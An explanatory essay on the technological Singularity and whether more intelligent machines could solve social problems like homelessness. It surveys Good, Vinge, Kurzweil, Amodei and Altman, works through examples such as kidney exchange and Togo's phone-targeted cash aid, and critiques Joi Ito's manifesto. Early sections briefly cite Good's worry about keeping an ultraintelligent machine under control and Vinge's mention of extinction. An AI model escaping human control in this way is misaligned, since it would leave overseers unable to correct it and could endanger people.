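# Reductionism and the Singularity: can social problems be solved by computation?

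## What the Singularity, reductionism and a computable problem are

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. Those who expect it usually think it will come through recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems. Many also expect the resulting machines to solve problems that people have failed to solve, including social problems such as poverty and homelessness. Critics answer that a society is not the kind of thing a machine can solve, and they call the belief that it is reductionism. By this they mean managing a whole through a few of its parts or measures, confident that nothing important is left out.

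Writers have used the word "Singularity" in several senses since the 1950s, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

### From Good to Kurzweil

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann told his colleague Stan Ulam that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes Ulam's recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and adds that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman machines.

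I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on ciphers with Alan Turing during the war, brought machines into the idea of the Singularity. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) pointed out that a good enough machine could design a better one. He said this would lead to an "explosion" that might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race.

The passage that later writers quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper starts from the belief that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would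 leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge's quotation includes this condition, but many others omit it. The argument doesn't specify how much each machine improves on the last. If each improvement is only half as large as the one before, intelligence levels off instead of exploding.

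Vinge gave the event its name. His own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed remarks on it to a piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Long Now Foundation recounts that in his fiction of the following years, characters who have missed the event call it "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". In the 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology.

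Vinge argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. Vinge thought a machine of Good's kind would be no more a tool of humankind than people are tools of rabbits. He wrote that things could get "pretty bad", with extinction among the possibilities.

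Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a researcher at Google, has probably done most to make the idea popular. He bases his argument instead on a long historical trend, in which the self-improving machine is a late episode. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next. In his account, better methods bring the next ones sooner, so the rate of progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each unit of time. Success also attracts money and people, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and then a new method takes over and growth continues.

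Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he derived his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Ten years at twice the starting rate make 20 years of progress, the next ten at four times the rate make 40, and ten decades of this make 20,460. (Smooth doubling gives about 14,800, which hardly affects the argument.) The weak point is the unit, because there is no agreed measure of a "year of progress" and the result depends on a judgment about which inventions count as major shifts.

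The evidence is firmer for computing. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, and Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. In 2001 he had put it at one year, down from three years in the early twentieth century, and had taken the fall as a sign that the growth rate was itself increasing. If the two figures measure the same thing, the growth rate has stopped increasing, and the trend is now ordinary exponential growth, sustained over some eighty years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, but the trend doesn't prove this. On Kurzweil's own account, each computing method eventually reaches its limits, so the growth continues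 only if the next method arrives in time, and in 2001 he could point to only five methods in the history of computing.

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to about 2045 and pictures it as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and become millions of times more capable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), whose first chapter is available from the Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs*, he wrote that the event would let people "overcome age-old human problems", but warned that it would also amplify their ability to act on destructive inclinations.

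### Three meanings of one word

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress along a smooth curve, so forecasters can predict when developments will arrive. An intelligence explosion is self-improvement strong enough to make AI capabilities grow faster than exponentially for some time. Either could happen without the other. The horizon claim is that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours direct events. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes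 the Singularity as a hypothetical end state, the intelligence explosion as the process leading to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process.

Despite its name, the Singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Exponential growth has no such point. As Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains, exponential growth means only that a quantity grows in proportion to its size, and a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the doublings have to speed up. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit into two years. In the usual growth equation, whether AI could grow like that depends on how strongly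 its present capability contributes to further improvement. Kurzweil calls his use of the word a metaphor and says that growth rates will stay finite. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) required only a place "where some regularity property is lost".

The meanings can also conflict. In Vinge's sense, the Singularity is a horizon beyond which people can't predict good or bad outcomes, so somebody who uses the word that way has little ground for saying that the Singularity will end poverty. In 2001 Kurzweil held that people can still make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". By 2024 he granted that nobody can describe that life with confidence, but he still expected it to be profoundly better if humanity meets the challenges on the way.

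### Reduction and reductionism

Kurzweil's forecast is part of a larger view of the history of the universe as a history of information processing. The Kurzweil Library chapter divides this history into six epochs: atoms, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of brains with technology, and a universe full of intelligence. Someone who holds this view could easily conclude that a society is also an arrangement of information, and that a better processor would run it better.

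Reduction is a very successful scientific method. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the average energy of its moving molecules and ignore almost everything else about them. Epidemiologists sort a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, then use those numbers and the rates of infection and recovery to estimate when an outbreak will peak. Modelers know that such models omit things, but claim that the omissions do not matter much for the question at hand.

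The reductionism that critics attack is the belief that a simplified description is complete, rather than just adequate for the question at hand. An epidemiologist who advises closing schools because a model predicts fewer infections is using a reduction, but becomes a reductionist if they believe that the predicted infections settle the matter and that the children's education and the parents' jobs need no further thought.

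Philosophers also use "reductionism" for the thesis that a society consists only of people, people only of cells, and cells only of atoms. A person can accept this and still deny that any usable model captures a society. A housing department has a waiting list, a budget and a count of people sleeping outdoors, but no access to data about atoms. The argument about computing society is mostly about lists and counts like these.

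### What a computation needs

A problem is ready for a computer when someone can specify the input, a procedure that turns it into an output in a finite number of steps, and a test for whether the output is correct.

Finding the quickest route from A to D is a problem of this kind. The input is a map with travel times: A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5 and C to D takes 8. The procedure, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, repeatedly picks the nearest junction whose best time is not yet fixed and fixes that time. From A, the nearest is C, at 2 minutes. B comes next, at 3 minutes, because going through C is quicker than taking the direct road. The total time to D is 8 minutes through B and 10 by the direct road from C, so the quickest route is A–C–B–D. To test this answer, one checks that no road offers a shortcut to any junction.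 If none does, no quicker route exists.

A problem is computable, in the strict sense, if some procedure gives the right answer for every permitted input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists for some clearly stated problems, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Other problems are computable, but the procedure would take longer than the age of the universe. Critics of using computation to solve social problems often start with a more basic objection, that nobody has clearly stated the problems to be solved.

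AI has made some of its most striking advances in mathematics, where problems are stated clearly and answers can be checked strictly. As of December 2026, the strongest models have solved famous, long-standing open problems in the field. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

For "reduce homelessness", the gaps are in the input and the procedure. The input would be a description of who is homeless, and several definitions are in use. One counts only people sleeping outdoors on a single winter night. Adding people in shelters gives a larger number, and adding families sleeping on relatives' floors raises it again. The procedure would include building flats, raising benefits, treating addiction and changing planning rules, which all depend on people who may refuse to act.

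The test is harder still, because a city can lower its outdoor count by housing people, buying them bus tickets to another city or arresting them, and the count alone does not show which it did. To rule out the bus tickets and the arrests, somebody has to decide what the count was for. Officials, neighbors and homeless people are unlikely to agree on that, which is one reason the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked".

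A computer can handle some parts of homelessness. Once a council has specified who qualifies, which flats are empty and what makes a good match, assigning households to flats is a computation much like finding a route. How much of the problem remains after people have separated out such parts depends on the nature of homelessness, not on facts about computers.

### Three claims that can come apart

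In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already sketched most of the promise. He predicted an "explosive development in science" once machines could design their own successors, and guessed that it would come in 1978. He wrote that the machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions", which would be needed because the end of disease would bring overpopulation and efficient robots would bring unemployment. The suggestions would have to be sensible and come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Good was joking about the boxes, but he was also conceding that a correct suggestion changes nothing until people accept it.

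Hopes for the Singularity combine the claims that AI will improve itself very fast, that such AI could solve social problems, and that people would flourish as a result. Flourishing here means that a life or a community goes well in areas such as health, relationships, purpose and freedom to act.

AI systems could improve themselves quickly without reducing homelessness. Suppose they design better chips and better training methods every month. A city might then have an excellent plan for 10,000 flats but still need land, votes to change the zoning and two years to build. More intelligence might shorten each of these delays, but we can't infer that from the speed of the chips.

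AI could also have real power over social problems and still leave people no better off. Imagine a system that reduces the number of people sleeping outdoors to zero by placing each person in the first free room anywhere. A man who used to sleep near his sister's house now has a room of his own, but it is forty miles from anyone he knows, and he was given no say in the move. His health may improve while his relationships and his freedom get worse. Kurzweil's warning about destructive inclinations points to a worse case, in which a government that considers some of its citizens a problem gains the power to act on that view.

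A government could also reduce homelessness with more houses and ordinary software, without an intelligence explosion. Proof that AI is rapidly improving itself would therefore not settle whether computation can solve social problems, and the forecast of rapid self-improvement could still be correct if someone proved that no machine can compute a society.

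## The case that more intelligent machines would solve social problems

The hope that AI will solve social problems rests on a four-step argument. Human intelligence, working through science and technology, produced most past gains in health and wealth. Many problems that people call social have a technical core, and solving that part makes the whole problem smaller. Computers have repeatedly done things that experts thought they couldn't do. Far more intelligence should therefore bring far more progress, on social problems as well as scientific ones.

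The first step is the best supported. Life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 in the twentieth century, largely through medicine, sanitation and better food. John Danaher notes in *Techno-Optimism* that writers who collect such figures usually treat technology as the immediate cause, but credit science and the free exchange of ideas with making it possible. A machine that invents things doesn't automatically supply the institutions that put them to good use. Danaher defends only a modest optimism, which depends on institutions that select technologies well.

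The third step rests on a long run of surprises. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016, when many programmers had expected that to take another decade. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, then outdid decades of careful physical modeling. In all these cases, people could state the problem exactly and check the answer, so the record is weaker evidence about problems like homelessness. Optimists reply that older programs needed exact rules, which is one reason nobody has mechanized the law, with its deliberately vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment". *Machines of Loving Grace* describes AI as the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". If so, computers can now work on problems that nobody has specified exactly, though someone still has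 to decide whether their judgments are good.

### Hunger and fertilizer

The dispute about solutionism is mainly about the second step, that social problems often have a technical core. Critics use the word for the habit of treating social and political questions as well-defined problems with technical solutions. In *Why I'm a proud solutionist* (2021), Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, adopts it as a compliment. He argues that optimists are often too quick to play down problems, and pessimists too reluctant to believe in solutions. A solutionist, in his sense, admits that the problem is real and works to solve it.

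Crawford's main example is the British chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that Europe was in danger of running out of food. *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*, a later chapter by Crawford, gives the calculation. At the average yield of the time, 12.7 bushels of wheat an acre, population would outgrow the supply after 1931. Yields of 20 bushels would feed another thirty years of growth, but would require 12 million tons of nitrate fertilizer a year. Chile, the only large source, exported 1.2 million. Crookes called on chemists to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process for this, which now supplies over 99 percent of the world's nitrogen fertilizer.

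The fear of famine returned in the 1960s. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne declared that the battle to feed humanity was lost, and called for population control, by compulsion if necessary. India sterilized more than eight million people in 1975 alone, many under pressure. Meanwhile, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short, disease-resistant wheat that made better use of fertilizer. Wheat yields in Mexico rose from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500. Since 1968, the daily calorie supply per person has risen by 20 percent in Pakistan and 28 percent in India, although their combined population has almost tripled.

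This history is a strong answer to the charge that technical solutions neglect people. People who blamed hunger on too many births turned to coercion, while Borlaug's wheat removed much of the excuse for it. But Crawford chose these cases knowing how they had turned out, and they also show how hard solutions are to foresee. The wheat harvest of 1931 was a record, mostly because tractors and hardier varieties let farmers cultivate more land, an expansion Crookes had thought unlikely. More grain did not end hunger either. Borlaug said in his Nobel speech that half the world was still undernourished.

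Crawford's solutionism is also milder than the kind that critics attack. A person can work hard on solutions without believing that every problem has a technical one. The economist Noah Smith goes a little further, as Elkus (2020) recounts in *Three Cheers for Solutionism?* Smith complained that critics had spent a decade teaching people to trust politics and cultural change instead of technology, and that political leaders had then failed to fight COVID effectively. Meanwhile, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months.

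### What more intelligence would add

Even if intelligence produced past progress, more intelligence might not produce much more progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes up this question in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do in its first five to ten years.

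Amodei rejects two predictions about more intelligent machines. One is that they would transform the world in days, which he considers impossible because experiments and construction take time. The other is that they would add very little because data and social factors already limit the pace of progress. He thinks the truth lies in between, and to find it he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes that we similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

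The answer depends on what else the task needs, and Amodei names five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is. The second is data. Physicists can't choose between theories that no particle accelerator has tested, and superintelligent physicists might do little better. The third is that some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days. The fourth is people, whose laws, habits and governments Amodei doesn't want AI to override. The fifth is physical law, which can't be broken.

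Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the same limits would apply to the better AI. His case for social progress therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

### From biology to government

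Amodei is most confident about biology, where he once worked. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He argues that a shortage of clever enough researchers seems to have delayed these discoveries, since the same few people make them repeatedly, often on small budgets. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

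Most of this is evidence that talent has been scarce. It doesn't show how soon experiments would start to limit progress once talent was plentiful, and Amodei calls his figures guesses. He doubts that even the AI he imagines could make a century of advances in biology in one year. But he expects most diseases to be prevented or cured, and thinks most mental illness will be too.

Amodei is less sure about poverty. Greater intelligence clearly does a lot to advance technology, whereas an economy is complex and full of people who may not cooperate. Corruption and poverty also make each other worse. He doubts that AI could centrally plan a whole economy, and doesn't think governments should let it. He puts more hope in campaigns like the one that eradicated smallpox, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

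He describes a dream scenario in which the developing world's economy grows 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 per person, to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China is at roughly $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years, or longer if the population grows.

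On peace and government, Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy in the way he thinks it will favor health. Unlike a disease, a rival government can use AI too. AI could also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. An advantage in intelligence helps the side that has it, but if both sides gain equally, the conflict may remain unchanged. Amodei hopes that democracies will keep the lead, and that AI will help courts be more impartial and citizens claim benefits they are legally entitled to. He allows that these ideas may be "unrealistically utopian".

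He is less confident where people, rather than experiments, limit progress. He worries, for example, that some people will refuse the benefits of AI, which he calls the "opt-out problem". He thinks it would be wrong to coerce them and expects most to change their minds. But some of them may understand the benefits and still not want them.

### Plenty for everyone

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes a broader claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He describes intelligence and energy as the fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. With these "(and good governance)", he writes, people could in theory have anything else. Good governance covers most of what Amodei was unsure about. Altman also predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights, and in mathematics it has.

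Altman's most useful prediction about social problems is that the world will grow rich so quickly that governments can seriously consider policies they could never afford before. Some social conflicts are fights over a fixed budget. A city that can pay for both flats and addiction treatment no longer has to choose between them. More money helps less when the scarce thing is land in a particular neighborhood or the neighbors' consent.

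Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg signed in August 2026, argues that nobody can objectively define the best life for everyone and that no technology can align with everyone's conflicting values at once. Critics of reductionism would welcome this premise. It leads Meta to reject a single benevolent superintelligence that runs things well. Meta proposes instead to give everyone a personal AI agent and let people and their agents check one another, as competitors do in a market.

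Zuckerberg illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the merits would decide more cases than they do today. The lawyers would have to be equally good, though, and Meta plans to auction extra computing power, so a richer litigant could buy back some of the old advantage. Personal agents also do little to settle disputes over what a community should do together. If a city proposes a homeless shelter, agents will argue well both for the people who need it and for the people who object.

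### Kidney exchange

Ordinary software has already helped with some social problems, including the shortage of kidneys. Many patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to donate to them but can't, because their blood types are incompatible or the patient has antibodies against the donor's tissue. Almost every country forbids buying a kidney. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a design for letting such patients exchange donors, and hospitals in New England soon set up a program with their help.

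In one group of three patient-donor pairs, patient 1 has type A blood and a type B donor. Patient 2 has type B blood and a type A donor. Patient 3 and donor 3 are both type A, but patient 3 has antibodies against that donor. If blood type is the only other barrier, donor 1 can give only to patient 2, donor 2 can give to patient 1 or patient 3, and donor 3 can give only to patient 1.

The software looks for closed loops, in which every donor gives a kidney and every patient gets one. Here it finds two:

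- Pairs 1 and 2 swap donors, which makes two transplants and leaves patient 3 waiting.
- Donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1, which makes three transplants.

The loops share pairs 1 and 2, so only one can go ahead. Let x be 1 if the program chooses the swap and 0 if it doesn't, and define y the same way for the three-way loop. The program maximizes 2x + 3y, subject to x + y ≤ 1, so it picks the three-way loop. With hundreds of pairs, it looks for the set of loops that gives the most transplants without using any pair twice.

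Surgeons usually limit loops to two or three pairs because they operate on everyone at about the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Finding the best set of loops is very hard in the worst case, but by 2007 computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University could do it for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs.

Computers could arrange kidney exchanges because nearly everyone agreed that more transplants were better, blood tests showed who could give to whom, and hospitals were willing to pool their patients. Congress helped in 2007 by clarifying that an exchange doesn't count as a sale. Some remaining difficulties are social. People have to decide how much priority to give a child or a patient who is hard to match, and hospitals have an incentive to match their easy pairs privately and send only the difficult ones to the pool. American hospitals perform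 roughly a thousand exchange transplants a year, while about 90,000 people wait for a kidney. Kidney exchange works without settling whether donors should be paid, so that dispute continues.

### Cash aid in Togo

In April 2020 the government of Togo began paying about $10 every two weeks to people the pandemic had put out of work. The program, called Novissi, first served informal workers around the capital. When the government wanted to extend it to the rural poor, it had no register of who they were, and its last census, from 2011, hadn't recorded wealth.

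*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the researchers developed with Togo's government. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of mobile phone users about their living standards and trained a program to predict the answers from each person's phone records. The researchers explain in *How AI helped deliver cash aid to many of the poorest people* that rich and poor people call, text and buy data differently. The program then scored the other subscribers, and those it rated poorest qualified for aid.

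The money would reach only 29 percent of people in those cantons, so the researchers tested how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss. In a survey of 8,915 subscribers, the phone method missed 53 percent. Paying everyone in the poorest districts or cantons until the money ran out would have missed 61 to 67 percent, and choosing people at random would have missed about 70 percent. The phone method was the best the government could use at the time. However, the researchers had to estimate who was poor from survey answers, and that estimate captured only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

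The phone method's advantage was also fragile. When Aiken and colleagues simulated a nationwide program, the phone method missed 50 percent of the poorest, while a rule that paid agricultural workers missed 48 percent. Using a full and recent household register would have missed about 37 percent, but Togo did not have one. When the model or the phone data were 18 months old, the phone method lost nearly all of its advantage over choosing recipients by where they lived.

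The same researchers later ran a randomized trial of the payments, reported in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023). Surveys showed that the money improved people's food security and mental health. The improvement didn't show up in the phone data, so a government that relied on that data alone might have concluded that the program didn't work.

In Togo, too, before the computation began, the government had chosen the goal of reaching the poorest subscribers in the poorest places, the phone companies had supplied their records, and a ministry and the charity GiveDirectly were ready to act on the results. A more intelligent program might have made fewer mistakes with the same records, but it could not have helped people without mobile phones, because the government had decided to make the payments by phone.

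## Joi Ito's case against treating society as computable

Joi Ito, an entrepreneur who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2011 to 2019, thinks that people who expect computers to solve social problems misunderstand what a society is. He argued this in *Resisting Reduction* (2017), a manifesto against the Singularity that he also posted on his own site as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*. The manifesto grew partly out of discussions of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950s book by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organizations use feedback to steer themselves.

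The manifesto moves quickly between biology, economics and music, and Ito doesn't number his steps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ecosystem regulates itself because many "currencies" circulate in it and none can buy all the others.
2. Modern society pursues mainly money and power, so it lacks this kind of regulation.
3. Belief in the Singularity carries the same pursuit of exponential growth into computing.
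4. The belief assumes that the world is knowable, and that a powerful enough computer could simulate it and solve its problems.
5. But societies are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts change their behavior in response to one another and to attempts at control. Anyone who studies or manages a society is also part of it.
6. People should therefore help such systems flourish instead of trying to control them.

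Steps 4 and 5 matter most for whether a society is computable. They could be right even if Ito is wrong about ecosystems and companies.

### Currencies and cancers

Ito uses "currency" to mean a molecule that one living process makes and another uses. Plants turn water, carbon dioxide and sunlight into glucose and oxygen, and animals live on both. When one organism's output becomes abundant, others evolve to consume it, which limits the build-up. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the change that set it off, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. But money can buy nearly anything, including the means of making more money, so a fortune tends to grow through positive feedback.

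Ito compares companies that put growth first to cancers. A healthy cell limits its own growth and destroys itself if it strays into the wrong organ, while a cancer cell keeps multiplying. The comparison conveys Ito's fear but proves nothing about companies. Companies lose customers to competitors, go bankrupt and face laws and courts. Ito would need evidence about companies to show that these checks are too weak. Money is also not quite a master currency, since most democracies keep some things, such as kidneys and votes, off the market.

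The biology also has implications Ito wouldn't accept. An ecosystem keeps the number of rabbits steady by letting foxes and hunger kill the surplus. A cell that destroys itself for the good of the body is a perfect cog, yet Ito takes from Wiener a warning against treating people as cogs. Wiener wrote that when an organization uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", and not as responsible human beings, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". A housing officer who must refuse everyone who scores below 60 on a form, whatever she learns in the interview, is working as part of a machine even if the form is on paper, so the warning applies with or without AI. It rests on a view of what we owe to people, and no fact about ecosystems supports that view.

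Ito could reply that he needs the ecosystem only as an example of lasting order without a controller or a single goal. The ecosystem is such an example, but it doesn't show that a society with one dominant currency must fail.

Wiener called corporations machines of flesh and blood. Ito adds the large technology companies, "the machines of bits", and says that believers in the Singularity largely run them. He calls this belief a religion, and points out that the start of an S-curve, which later levels off, looks much like an exponential. Ito argues that the worship of growth came first and that the Singularity is its "natural evolution". Boing Boing's *Resisting Reduction Manifesto* (2017) reversed this order when it summarized him as saying that Singularity thinking is at the root of the unrestrained pursuit of profit. If Ito is right, persuading everyone in Silicon Valley that no Singularity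 is coming would not solve the main problem.

Ito also quotes Wiener's remark that a person can believe in progress as a fact without believing in it as an ethical principle. Someone could accept all of Kurzweil's figures for computing power and still question its purpose.

### A knowable world

According to Ito, believers in the Singularity think computers will handle the messiness of the real world just as they have handled other problems that people said computers couldn't solve. Some imagine something like Soviet central planning, but with full information and unlimited power, while others imagine a more distributed system. All of them, Ito says, think the world is "tamable".

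This description fits Kurzweil best. It fits Vinge less clearly, because he sees the Singularity as a point past which people can't predict anything. But Ito accounts for this view too, saying that believers expect an outcome too complex for us to understand and trust that the system will understand and "solve" itself. The description is harder to apply to Amodei, who doubts that AI could plan an economy. His case assumes only that more intelligence would help, so an argument that the world isn't fully knowable doesn't affect most of it.

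Ito also compares companies to superintelligences. A company can outlive all its founders and is more than the sum of its parts, so he calls it "arguably an amortal super-intelligence", meaning one that doesn't die of old age. Since we already live with such entities, he finds it naive to expect more computing to solve the world's problems. The comparison does show that a powerful system doesn't necessarily have good goals. But companies mostly do what customers and shareholders pay for, so their record is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do if a city asked it to reduce homelessness.

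Ito writes that more computation makes us "only more computationally powerful", not more intelligent. That was easier to believe in 2017, before AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics. If solving them takes only computational power, then computational power includes much of what people used to call intelligence, and we can no longer use the distinction to identify what machines can't do.

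Ito could answer that he was writing about "us", and that a city doesn't become wiser about its homeless residents because a machine has proved a theorem. This is a good reply, but he would have to give up the general claim about computation. His argument would then depend on what is special about societies.

### Being the traffic

In Wiener's day, cybernetics mostly dealt with systems that an engineer could observe and regulate from outside, like a room with a thermostat. Ito calls this first-order cybernetics. Second-order cybernetics deals with systems that include the observer. Ito illustrates it with the designer Kevin Slavin's line "You're Not Stuck In Traffic--You Are Traffic."

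Suppose 1,000 people drive home every evening. The main road always takes 30 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 20 drivers on it. With 200 drivers it takes 20 minutes, so a navigation app that measures traffic as if from outside recommends it to everyone. If all 1,000 drivers follow the advice, the side road takes 60 minutes, because the app measured the traffic correctly but its advice then changed it.

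Ito argues that more resources and greater control won't be enough to solve climate change, poverty, chronic disease or terrorism, because these problems arise in complex adaptive systems, often as a result of earlier solutions such as endlessly rising productivity. He calls these systems "unknowable".

That doesn't follow, because a programmer who knows that drivers respond to the app can put their response into the model. If drivers keep switching to whichever road is faster, they stop when both take 30 minutes. With n drivers on the side road, that means 10 + n/20 = 30, so n = 400. The programmer can also calculate that the original split, with 200 drivers on the side road, gives the shortest average trip, at 28 minutes. But the calculation doesn't show which 200 people should get the quick road. *Cybernetics and Design* (2019) connects second-order cybernetics with wicked problems for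 a similar reason: people who frame such problems need to make their own values and viewpoint explicit.

Real drivers are less predictable than these, and voters, landlords and addicts are even less predictable. But knowing about something is different from controlling it. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather but can't change it, and doctors vaccinated people against smallpox long before anyone had identified a virus.

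Some of the systems thinkers Ito admires built simulations. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist whose work he relies on, co-wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Gary Zhexi Zhang recalls in *Systems Seduction* (2021) that the book used World3, a computer model of the whole planet, to warn that business as usual would bring collapse within a hundred years. Meadows and her colleagues evidently thought a complex system could be worth simulating even if nobody could control it.

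Ito calls these systems unknowable, but he seems to know a good deal about them, for example that diversity makes them more adaptable. His argument would be stronger if he claimed only that nobody can know a society in enough detail to steer it from outside. That would still count against a central planner with a very large computer, but not against the kidney exchanges or Togo's cash payments, in which people set the goal themselves and used software for one part of the problem.

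### Skinner and eugenics

One of Ito's examples of the harm people do when they apply oversimplified science to society comes from education. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described how rewards reinforce behavior, and educators designed schooling around his theory. Ito says learning scientists now know that this approach works only for a narrow range of learning, but many schools still rely on drill and practice. A child can learn multiplication tables that way, but probably not how to judge an argument.

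Eugenicists greatly oversimplified the role of genes in society and believed they could "fix humanity" by taking over from natural selection. Ito says their movement helped fuel the Nazi genocide.

Skinner's theory is a better example for Ito than eugenics. Reinforcement is real, but educators mistakenly treated it as the whole of learning. The eugenicists were wrong about genetics, but forced sterilization would have been an atrocity even if they had been right. India's sterilization campaign in the 1970s came about because officials treated people mainly as a number of births, not because they held a false theory of heredity.

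Ito picked failures, much as Crawford picked successes, so neither list shows how often simplification helps. Ito accepts that science needs simplification, and he quotes a paraphrase of Einstein, that everything should be as simple as possible "but no simpler". But his manifesto offers no way to tell in advance when a description has become too simple. Holzhey and Schillinger (2022) observe in their introduction to *The Case for Reduction* that calling something "irreducible" seems to give it an instant dignity. A critic who calls homelessness irreducible still has to name something that the city's figures leave out and that would change what the city ought to do.

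### Flourishing instead of control

Ito dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it suggests something separate from people. He proposes "extended intelligence", the intelligence of a whole system of people and machines. A hospital that took this view would care more about how patients fare when radiologists and software work together than about whether the software beats the radiologists. The idea overlaps with the Singularity, since Kurzweil also expects people and machines to merge, but he and Ito differ over what the combination is for.

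Ito's method is "participant design", in which the people inside a system design it and choose "Humility over Control". If a city practiced it, a man the housing department wanted to move forty miles from his sister would have a say in what counts as a good housing match.

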